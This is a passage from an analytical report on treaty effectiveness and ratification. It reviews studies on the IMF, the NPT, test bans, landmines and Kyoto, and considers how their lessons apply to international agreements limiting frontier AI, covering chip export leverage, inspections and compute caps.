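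*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had not accepted the article restricted payments in 76% of the yearly observations, compared with 26% for states that had. But much of the change came before acceptance. Among states that would later accept, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the four years beforehand. Once von Stein controlled for economic conditions, their conduct in those years was indistinguishable from that of states that had already accepted. The IMF contributed to this pattern by usually encouraging countries to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

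Some reasons for accepting the article are hard to measure, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein's method allows for them with two linked equations, which in simplified form are:

score for accepting = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

score for restricting = c + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + e

The x's are measured characteristics, such as economic growth, and u and e contain everything unmeasured. A government that believes in open markets has a high u and a low e, so the two are negatively correlated. An ordinary regression does not account for this correlation, so its estimate of the treaty's effect includes the effect of those beliefs. Von Stein estimated separate restriction equations for states that had accepted and states that had not. The correlation was −0.53 among those that had accepted and −0.34, which was not statistically significant, among those that had not.

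With this correction, acceptance made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after lifting its restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that the article mainly screens states, identifying those that intend to keep their markets open but doing little to hold them to it if their circumstances change.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a promise only serious governments are willing to make can still restrain those governments when they are later tempted to break it. They also argued that a government may lift its restrictions early because it intends to accept the article, in which case the improvement before acceptance is partly an effect of the treaty.

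Simmons and Hopkins also objected that one variable in von Stein's model predicted acceptance almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. Selection seemed to explain only a small part of the lower figure. When they reran the model assuming no unmeasured selection, the estimate for countries that had restricted payments in the past year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

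Their own solution was matching, which pairs each state that accepted with a similar one that did not. They looked at 66 countries from four years before acceptance to the year after, and searched 1,634 other six-year periods for comparisons. Most were poor comparisons, because the average one had a 2% estimated chance of ending in acceptance, compared with 43% for the countries that did accept. They found good matches for 42 to 47 countries. In the year after acceptance, these countries were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points.

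However, about two thirds of the matched countries still restricted payments in the year before they accepted, compared with only 31% of all accepting states in von Stein's figures. The IMF generally didn't let a country accept while it still had restrictions, so some of the matched countries must have lifted theirs to qualify. The 24 points may therefore include the effect of this entry requirement as well as any effect of the promise afterwards.

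Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the dispute with a model that links the two decisions, as von Stein's does, but assumes less about the form of the link. They found a smaller effect that lasted longer. Acceptance reduced the probability of restrictions by about 6 percentage points among states that accepted, and the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade. The reduction would have been 10.5 points among states that stayed out, which suggests that those states would have had to change more.

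| Estimate | Reduction in the probability of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of the two groups | 50 |
| Simmons, 2000 | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein | 13 at first, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 in the year after acceptance |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 for states that accepted, 10.5 for the rest |

Every correction removes about half or more of the original 50 points. A modest effect seems likely, but its size depends heavily on the method and on which states are considered. The strength of the unmeasured selection remains unclear even with the most flexible model, because its average estimate of the link between the two decisions is close to zero with a very wide margin of error.

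### Sulphur and nuclear weapons

All 21 parties to the Helsinki Protocol met its 30% target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half, but studies disagree about whether the protocol caused these cuts. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) found that it had no discernible effect after accounting for which countries had joined. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) followed 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and also found no significant effect. Isaksen (2020) constructed the comparison differently and found that the protocol did reduce emissions.

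Because the data cover only about thirty countries, estimates of the protocol's effect depend heavily on how a researcher projects each party's emissions without it. Around 1990, the collapse of communism closed much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry, reducing emissions in Czechoslovakia, a party to the protocol, as well as in Poland, a non-party. A researcher who handles this shock badly can easily find an effect that isn't there or miss a real one. The parties' 50% cut is therefore a poor measure of what the protocol achieved.

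The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a frontier AI limit because it requires most of its members to give up a powerful technology and admit inspectors. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn. Apart from South Sudan, the states now outside the treaty are India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons. But comparing them with members gives a badly distorted picture of the treaty's effect, because India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely to keep the option of having these weapons.

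Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating each state's chance of ratifying in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that had a similar estimated chance. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

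This is a nearly sixfold difference, and Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse it. Intentions could be such a factor, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has every reason to conceal it, and two states that look alike in the data may have had very different aims. But the treaty could also restrain a government that never chose to join. If a new leader with nuclear ambitions inherits membership, expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan to countries that might respond with sanctions or force. CSIS considers the study the best statistical evidence available but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. A moderate selection effect might mean that the treaty's true effect is smaller than sixfold, but it probably wouldn't change the direction.

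### A review of 224 studies

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review that they and their colleagues published in PNAS in 2022. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier in Nautilus. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect overall.

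The summary's title overstates this evidence. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and air pollution, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Simmons and Hopkins's estimate of 24 points has a standard error of about 10, so its Z-statistic is about 2.4. An effect of 5 points with a standard error of about 2 would get the same score. The method shows how clearly studies have detected effects, but not how large they are. A treaty with few members, or one studied with poor data, can score badly even if it works.

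The review also found that some treaties appeared to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. But every UN member except the United States has ratified it, so there are almost no non-parties to compare them with. Human rights monitors have become stricter over the decades, as Fariss argued in 2014, so a country's record can seem to get worse even if its conduct hasn't changed.

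Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature the review linked to better results. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The enforcement finding fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, although governments may agree to enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also had better results, which is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that starts with two founders.

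Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties seemed to have larger effects at signature than at ratification or later. They suggest that the attention and contact between officials during negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation. But states might also sign just after changing their policies for other reasons. The IMF data show this pattern, with the fewest restrictions in the year of acceptance and somewhat more afterwards.

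### Market pressure

A government can adopt rules that it never agreed to because banks, investors or foreign prosecutors put pressure on it to do so. The Financial Action Task Force, a body with about 40 members, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. These standards are not a treaty, and most countries are not members. The task force publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks then treat business with those countries as riskier.

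Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in line with the standards. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, estimated that being on the milder of the two lists reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Selection bias is less of a threat here than in most compliance research. The task force lists countries because their laws are weak, so Morse's result can't come from well-behaved governments signing up. Choosing countries this way could still bias the result, since those with weak laws have more room to improve. Listing also brings diplomatic attention and technical help, so some of the change may not be due to markets. The finding that listing speeds up legislation probably holds despite these objections, but passing a law is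 much easier than enforcing it.

American law lets prosecutors pursue foreign companies for bribing officials abroad if the companies have certain ties to the United States, such as shares traded there. Siemens, the German engineering company, paid American authorities $800 million under this law in 2008. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) found that countries whose companies had faced such cases were about twenty times as likely to enforce their own laws against foreign bribery.

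Most of these countries already belonged to an international convention that required them to punish foreign bribery, so this is not strictly evidence about non-parties. Access to the American market may have led them to do so when the obligation alone had not. The factor of twenty is less reliable, because American prosecutors tend to pursue companies from countries with large multinationals, and those countries also have more bribery to investigate and better-equipped prosecutors of their own. Some effect is plausible, especially since a government may prefer to punish its own companies rather than let the United States collect the fines.

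### Nuclear tests and shared restraint

States sometimes refrain from an activity because their rivals do too. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, about 40 a year. A treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996 but has never entered into force. From then until the end of 2025, the only states known to have set off a nuclear explosion were India and Pakistan, which both tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

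The ban did not cause all of this restraint, because much of it came before the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. By the time the treaty opened for signature, most of the nuclear powers had already decided they could do without tests. The United States had less to lose from stopping than its rivals because it had data from more than a thousand tests. A comparison of signatories with non-signatories would suffer from the same selection effect as the IMF data.

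The treaty may still have helped sustain the halt in testing. Signatories have a duty not to defeat its purpose, and its monitoring stations make secret tests difficult. They detected North Korea's first explosion, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Each nuclear power can therefore refrain from testing with some confidence that it would notice if another resumed. India and Pakistan never signed but also stopped testing after 1998, so this kind of restraint doesn't require a legal duty.

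Restraint that depends on rivals' restraint can end quickly. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The accusation that others were testing was enough to put the US moratorium on explosive tests in doubt, even though no other power had openly resumed them.

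### The stigma on landmines

The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but for a long time its conduct moved towards what the treaty required. It scattered about 118,000 mines during the 1991 Gulf War, most of them anti-vehicle mines. Over the next three decades, its only known use of anti-personnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and producing them in 1997.

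Campaigners see this as the effect of stigma, in which a weapon becomes so disreputable that even non-parties avoid it. The dates only partly support them, because Congress halted exports five years before governments signed the treaty, so American opinion was already changing. Even without stigma, American forces would have used fewer mines, because they usually fought alongside allies that the ban barred from helping them lay mines, and they had little need for defensive minefields in the wars they fought.

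American policy has since changed with the party in power. President Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024, Biden approved a shipment of the mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban. The Defense Department dropped Biden's restrictions in December 2025, the same month that three Baltic states left the treaty. If stigma had been the main cause of American restraint, that restraint should have been harder to reverse. Stigma probably made it politically harder to use mines, but not by enough to outweigh a perceived military need.

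### Emissions that moved abroad

States outside a treaty can also undermine it without intending to, because the activity it restricts may move to them. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a steel mill in a country with an emissions target could lose business to a mill in a country without one. The first country's emissions would then fall with little or no reduction in global emissions.

Aichele and Felbermayr's *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012) compared emissions inside a country with its carbon footprint, which also counts emissions released abroad to make the goods it imports. Accepting a Kyoto target reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but left the footprint unchanged. Their *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) found that countries with targets increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without them by about 8%. Many of the countries without targets, such as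 China, had ratified Kyoto, so the relevant distinction was whether a country had a target rather than whether it had joined the treaty.

To deal with selection, the first study used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict whether a country would accept a target, on the grounds that governments that like international agreements tended to join both. This method assumes that membership was otherwise unrelated to emissions, which may be wrong because such governments may also have favoured other climate policies. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before many countries ratified Kyoto, and the rapid growth of its exports everywhere may account for part of the rise in imported carbon.

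The unchanged footprint is the hardest of these results to explain by selection. Countries that cared about the climate were the most likely to accept targets, which should have made Kyoto look more effective than it was. If their footprints still didn't fall relative to those of other countries, the protocol probably achieved little during those years. The 7% cut in domestic emissions is easier to doubt, because the same selection could have contributed to it.

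### Leverage over a non-party to an AI agreement

Parties to a frontier AI limit would have the most leverage over outside states through the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Taiwan is not a member of the UN and couldn't simply ratify a treaty, so the parties would need a separate arrangement with it. If they reached one, a country without its own chip industry would have almost no other source of advanced chips.

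However, an export ban only stops new chips from arriving, and the cap in the 2025 draft is low enough that a country could exceed it with chips it already has. A thousand H100 processors cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Running at half their peak speed, they would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about 23 days. A run a hundred times larger would take them more than six years. The ban would therefore keep a non-party from training much larger models, but it wouldn't stop a country that already had a modest data centre from exceeding the cap.

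Access to cloud services is easier to withdraw than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer within hours, while chips a company already owns keep working. But the provider has to know who its customers are and what they are training, which is difficult if they use front companies or split a large job among several providers. Withdrawing access also gives the parties no leverage over a state that has enough data centres of its own.

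Market access creates pressure similar to that of the anti-money-laundering lists. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell their systems in Europe, so an American or Chinese company may follow rules like those in the Council of Europe's AI convention even if its government never ratifies. A researcher who compared parties with non-parties could then underestimate the effect of the rules, because they would have changed conduct in both groups. The EU's good conduct would not be evidence that the convention works either, because the act came first. Market access also gives the parties no leverage over a company that trains a dangerous model only for internal use or for its government, because they have no sale to block.

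Like other penalties, this leverage would be much weaker against the United States and China. American companies design the leading AI chips and run the biggest cloud services. If the United States stayed out, the parties could withhold Korean memory chips or chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, but those machines contain American components, and Washington could retaliate. If China stayed out, the parties would have less left to withhold, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 and China has built up its own chip industry in response. China could also retaliate, as it showed in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

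Some AI activities could move to a non-party much more easily than a steel mill can. Researchers can emigrate and take ideas for better algorithms with them. Anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them to another country in minutes. Large training runs are harder to move, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place, and chip factories take years to build anywhere. An agreement that monitored only data centres in its member states would therefore push research abroad first and the largest training runs last.

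Relocation would also do more damage to an AI agreement than it did to Kyoto. If a tenth of the steel industry moves abroad, a climate treaty still covers the rest, but a halt to frontier AI could fail because one capable laboratory moved to a willing host. The parties would need to keep chips away from possible hosts before the halt took effect, since they could do little about a large cluster already running there.

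Without inspections, a non-party's rivals could not rely on it to show the kind of restraint that has limited nuclear testing. A monitoring station can detect an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away. Satellites can find a large data centre and measure the heat it gives off, but they can't tell whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

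## How far models of past treaties can be carried over to AI

Satellites can't show whether a data centre outside an AI agreement is training a new model, so much depends on who joins. But the models that might predict who joins come from treaties on subjects such as ozone, fisheries and torture. Using them for AI assumes five things:

1. The models can predict ratifications that researchers did not use to fit them.
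2. AI agreements are similar enough to the treaties in the data.
3. The number of members measures a treaty's success.
4. Ratification is fast enough for the pace of AI.
5. Governments control the activity, even though companies carry it out.

None of these holds completely, and how much that matters depends on the agreement. Slow ratification, for example, harms a cap on training far more than a convention of general principles.

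### Forecasts and hindsight

A model can fit old records closely and still forecast badly, because it may have learned patterns that occur only in those records by chance. Its out-of-sample accuracy is how well it predicts cases that researchers did not use to fit it.

A model's accuracy is hard to judge when ratification is so rare. Koubi and colleagues' dataset has 907,304 rows, each for one state, treaty and year, and only about 1% contain a ratification. A model that always predicted "no" would be right about 99% of the time but would never predict a ratification.

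Precision and recall avoid this problem. Precision is the share of predicted ratifications that happened, and recall is the share of actual ratifications that the model predicted. Suppose 10,000 rows contain 100 ratifications, and a model flags 500 rows, 50 of them correctly. Its precision is 10% and its recall is 50%. Flagging fewer rows would usually raise precision and lower recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR) averages precision over every level of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the event rate, which is 0.01 in this example.

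Campbell and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR) of 0.70 for their network model, which estimates from the records which states influence which others, and 0.10 for a standard logit. If about 1% of the rows in their data are ratifications, the logit does ten times as well as guessing and the network model seventy times. A model with a constant precision of 0.70 would flag about 71 rows to find 50 ratifications, compared with 500 rows at a precision of 0.10.

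Those scores are for the data that both models were fitted to. Campbell and colleagues also fitted the models to successive ten-year windows and used them to predict later ratifications. In that test, the network model did "at least as well" as the logit, but the article's main text gives no figure. The network model's lead could have been large, but the researchers would probably have mentioned another sevenfold advantage. It seems safest to assume that the two models forecast about equally well, and that neither does much better than the 0.10 the logit scored on the data it was fitted to. Forecasts that accurate would still be much better than guessing, but most of the ratifications they predicted would not happen.

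Campbell and colleagues take the test as a sign that their model is not overfitting, and they did choose its settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data withheld from fitting. But the model could still overfit, because with 186 states and 162 treaties it has about 60,000 possible ties with which to fit at most 30,132 ratifications, one for each state-treaty pair. A new treaty also has no ratification record from which to estimate its ties to other treaties, so one of the model's two networks would have no estimated ties for an AI convention.

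The two models also give different estimates of what influences ratification. In the logit, a "hard" treaty has 14% lower odds of ratification, and assistance to developing countries more than doubles the odds. In the network model, the effects of hardness, income per person and trade openness disappear, and assistance raises the odds by only 31%, which is not statistically significant. The method shrinks small effects towards zero, so these effects may still exist. But if two models forecast about equally well and their estimated effects differ this much, their individual coefficients are less reliable than their forecasts.

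The direction of an effect is more reliable than its size. Spilker and Koubi, and later Koubi and colleagues, found that assistance raises the odds of ratification and that a global public good lowers them, although the two studies share some data. The predicted probabilities of ratification are the least reliable. Koubi and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical treaty that opens in 1950 and gives campaign groups little access to its meetings. Their model gives an average country a 12.5% chance of ratifying it in the first year, whereas the average for real environmental treaties is about 2%. The difference is probably because the example starts at the very edge of the data and fixes many other characteristics. The example is useful for comparing treaties with more and less access, but not for predicting how many states would join either.

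### Environmental treaties or arms control?

The odds of ratification vary a lot even among environmental treaties. In one of Koubi and colleagues' models, the odds are 2.3 times as high for pollution treaties as for other treaties, and 40% lower for ocean treaties. The data also include some treaties that concern weapons, whose odds are 4% lower in that model but 65% higher in another. The second model controls for sulphur emissions and so loses some countries and years. An estimate that changes this much is almost no help in predicting how states would receive a new weapons treaty.

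The strongest predictor in the first model is taking part in the negotiations, which multiplies a state's odds by 5.6. Some of this effect must come from regional treaties, since few countries outside a region attend talks about its fisheries. Participation would be little help in predicting who joins the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened only to the organisation's members and to others that had helped negotiate it.

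A limit on frontier AI looks like arms control, which governments rarely agree to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling because the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save money by limiting their weapons together. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, so they ask why states so often refuse.

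Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. They may also discover where its forces are weak or how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In a simplified version of their model, which ignores discounting, a state keeps a promise not to arm if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the state loses if the deal ends, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

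If S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitors need to catch at least 33% of the attempts that fail. If the chance of success is 20%, they need to catch at least 88%. If inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60% would expose so many secrets that the other side would rather exploit them than keep the deal, an agreement is possible when the chance of success is 10% but not when it is 20%.

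Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Checking a limit on military aircraft would have required intrusive inspections, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had. The United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval limits, but a whole extra battleship would have been hard to hide.

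A state that refuses to admit inspectors isn't necessarily cheating. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and what the inspectors learned could have helped it do so. A government that kept inspectors out of a data centre might likewise be protecting secrets unrelated to banned training.

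Better inspection methods can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anytime, anywhere, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. Later in the decade, negotiators settled for access to one missile factory on each side, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others. This led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to the change in how both sides judged the security risk. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted better relations with the West, so the inspection method may deserve less credit.

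AI has more in common with aircraft than with battleships, because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one, and a data centre that does either may hold valuable models and algorithms. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. But advanced chips are easier to count than software, because they are expensive physical objects from a few suppliers. Negotiators still lack an equivalent of the missile sensor, a device that would show whether chips were training a banned model and reveal nothing else.

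*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The researchers point out that AI is mostly software, develops faster and is dominated by private companies, and that governments don't agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Many doubt that an AI agency could simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. Baker (2023), one of the more hopeful, argues that verification could become manageable if it focused on chips.

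Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful despite the differences, because it supplies concepts, warnings and precedents for ambitious proposals. That seems right, but none of these uses requires estimating a probability. The review also covers only works written to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so Hatz was likely to find the comparison useful. The biggest weakness for forecasting is that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can use it to calculate how often rivals agree to give up a decisive technology.

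Arms control is rare, but hostile governments have agreed to it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that it has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Bad relations between the United States and China therefore don't by themselves rule out an agreement to limit AI, and the design of the inspections may matter more than how well the two governments get along.

The best comparison depends on the agreement and on whose decision we want to predict. The Council of Europe's convention can be compared with human rights treaties and the softer environmental treaties. For an agreement limiting frontier AI, the two founders' decisions are best compared with those in arms control. Other countries' decisions to follow them are more like decisions to join the Montreal Protocol, which includes trade restrictions, or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state joined.

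These data contain no good comparison for political commitments. IEADB, a large database of international environmental agreements, leaves out declarations and codes of conduct. The history of nuclear safety offers a few cases. According to Hatz, Ding (2024) studied American efforts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing the more complex kinds required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China may face the same difficulty if they try to share methods for testing advanced models.

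### Membership and capability

Ratification models give every state equal weight. This makes sense for a human rights treaty, because each new member may protect another population, but much less sense when most of the dangerous activity takes place in a few countries.

A treaty can include most states and still cover little of the world's capacity to train frontier models. Suppose two states have 90% of that capacity and 188 others share the rest. If only the 188 join, the treaty has 99% of states but covers 10% of capacity. Measuring a forecast's accuracy by the share of states it gets right has the same problem, because a forecast for the 186 states in Campbell and colleagues' data could be wrong about just the United States and China and still be right about 99% of states.

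Once the countries leading in AI have joined an agreement to limit frontier AI, wider membership matters because a single country outside it could host a banned project. The number of members could therefore be a reasonable measure of the agreement's later growth, but not of whether it has started to work.

Skyler Cranmer, one of the researchers behind the network model, thinks it also applies to the most powerful states. "Superpowers can influence each other even if they're rivals," Cranmer said in an account by Ohio State University's Mershon Center. The evidence is the model's estimate of how much the United States influenced Russia's decision to join the UN climate convention, but Russia's record on other treaties makes that estimate doubtful.

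Campbell and colleagues also estimated how that American ratification changed the chances that 11 powerful states would ratify the climate convention and five other treaties, including the Law of the Sea and the landmine ban. No state's chance of ratifying any of them fell by more than 0.3 percentage points. In an AI race, one leader's ratification could make the other much less willing to join. Results from these treaties can't show how likely that is, because ratification hardly ever had that effect in them.

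Researchers could instead measure the share of capability that a treaty covers, or whether all its pivotal states have joined. Either measure would be more relevant but would leave them with very little data, because few past treaties have depended on two particular states, and those few differ in many other ways.

### Waiting for ratification while AI improves

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU became the first to ratify it 20 months later. That isn't unusually slow for a treaty, but AI can change a lot in that time.

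METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the pace of AI progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 47-fold in 20 months.

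Even a treaty that took effect quickly would lag behind AI development. The Paris Agreement took almost 11 months to enter into force, long enough for AI models' time horizons to grow eightfold if the trend continues. States are most likely to ratify a treaty in its first three years, and over three years the same trend would produce a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, and a longer time horizon doesn't make a model more dangerous by the same factor. But a government could easily be voting on a treaty whose drafters had never seen the kind of system it now regulates.

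Improvements in AI systems would do little harm to the Council of Europe's convention, because the duty to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated would not become obsolete.

The longer ratification takes, the less a cap on training compute protects, because better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same 10^24 operations. Ratification models don't account for this, since they treat a treaty's requirements as fixed from the day it opens. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better algorithms would raise both the chance that a secret project succeeds and the gain from success. Inspections that were strict enough when negotiators agreed on them might be too weak by the time the last legislature votes.

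Ratification dates can make treaties look slower to take effect than they are, because governments sometimes change policy before they ratify, as Baccini and Urpelainen found with car emission standards. The United States and China could halt their largest AI training runs as soon as they signed an agreement, but each would need some way to check that the other had stopped.

It is hard to say whether rapid AI progress would make ratification more or less likely. A frightening new capability could push governments to act, as the attacks of September 2001 did with the terrorism financing convention, though the attacks mostly led to signatures rather than ratifications. Such a capability could also convince the leading country that it is about to win, and so make it less willing to ratify. Researchers also have trouble keeping up, and Hatz notes that the most relevant nuclear comparison may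 change faster than they can study it.

### Governments and the companies they regulate

Treaties often regulate companies. Private firms made most of the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol phased out, and governments carried out the treaty through national law. Regulating AI companies by treaty would therefore not be unusual, and a government with competent regulators could probably stop its companies from running large, visible training projects.

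An AI safety agreement would have less control over models that already exist. Once a company has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, no government can recall every copy. Hatz's review mentions this as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Governments also controlled early nuclear technology, since they employed the experts and owned the factories. With AI, a government may know less than its own companies about what they are building, and it can't promise another country more than it can check at home.

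Private ownership might make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal fewer secrets at sites run by civilian firms with no security role, and in countries where a free press has already published much of what inspectors would see. By that reasoning, China, where the government controls the press, would have more to lose from inspections than the United States.

The interwar disarmament talks suggest that data centres being often civilian is only a limited advantage for inspection. Aircraft factories were often civilian too, but they could switch to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to watch the whole industry. Data centres present the same problem, and their commercial secrets could be as valuable to a rival government as military ones.

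Ratification models include a country's income and institutions, but usually not its government's ability to control a particular industry, so they can't show how much that ability matters. Adding a measure of it would not help much with AI, because so few countries have companies that train frontier models.

### Negotiations that never produced a treaty

A treaty enters the data only after negotiators have agreed on a text. IEADB includes agreements that never entered into force, which is better than counting only successes, but it omits talks that collapsed without an agreement.

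Many arms control efforts have failed to produce a treaty. Between the world wars, the major powers did not agree on a treaty limiting land or air forces, and American and Soviet talks on freezing their missile forces failed in 1964. The best-known example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

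Leaving out negotiations that collapse makes strict agreements look easier to achieve than they are. Suppose governments hold ten negotiations on strict limits, eight collapse, and both leading powers ratify one of the two resulting treaties. Data on completed treaties alone would show a success rate of 50%, but the true rate would be 10%.

This bias pushes estimates up, while counting states that could never have joined pushes them down. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, because the first is probably largest for demanding agreements between rivals and the second is largest for regional agreements.

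Governments have already negotiated the Council of Europe's convention, so the bias from studying only negotiated treaties hardly affects forecasts of who will ratify it. The bias matters much more for the 2025 draft agreement to limit frontier AI, because researchers wrote it and no government has had the chance to remove the parts it would refuse. Forecasts for the current draft based on ratification rates of negotiated treaties would therefore be too high.

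A failed negotiation may only delay a treaty, so it would be wrong to count every failure as a permanent refusal. Talks on limiting missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972, after satellites had made missiles easier to count. Their first talks on intermediate-range missiles broke down in 1983, and they signed a treaty four years later. A dataset that ended before these agreements would have wrongly recorded both cases as refusals.

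### Which findings carry over

The table assumes that a government has a specific text in front of it.

| Finding from past treaties | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A signature is a poor guide to ratification | Yes | Legislatures can still delay or reject what diplomats support |
| Supermajority rules make ratification less likely | Yes | The US Senate's two-thirds rule applies to treaties on any subject |
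| Good conduct by members doesn't prove that a treaty works | Yes | States that already meet an AI treaty's terms are the likeliest to join |
| Average ratification rates | With adjustment | They suit a framework convention better than a limit between rivals |
| States tend to follow their neighbours | With adjustment | This fits the European convention, but the dangers of frontier AI are global |
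| Assistance attracts members | With adjustment | It could attract poorer states but not the two leaders |
| Trade restrictions bring in outsiders | With adjustment | They would work best against states that can't make advanced chips |
| Strict entry rules help small groups cooperate | With adjustment | Two founders are a small group, but they also need inspections and a way out |
| Hard treaties attract fewer ratifications | With adjustment | The direction probably holds, but the measured effect is too small for a cap on training |
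| Monitoring doesn't deter ratification | No | Environmental monitoring is usually weak and reveals few military secrets |
| Industrial lobbying has no clear effect on ratification | No | A ban would leave AI companies little to gain by waiting to lobby over its implementation |
| Norms spread quickly once a third of states accept them | No | A third of states could join without any that train frontier models |
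| Estimates of how much one major power influences another | No | They come from undemanding treaties and a handful of decisions |

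## Forecasts for three kinds of AI agreement

Past treaties resemble some AI agreements much more than others, so each kind needs its own forecast. Political declarations have no ratification dates, but governments publish lists of who endorsed them. The Council of Europe's convention has a two-year record of signatures and one ratification. An agreement to limit frontier AI has no record, so any forecast has to start from assumed numbers and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions affect the result most.

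### Who endorsed eight declarations

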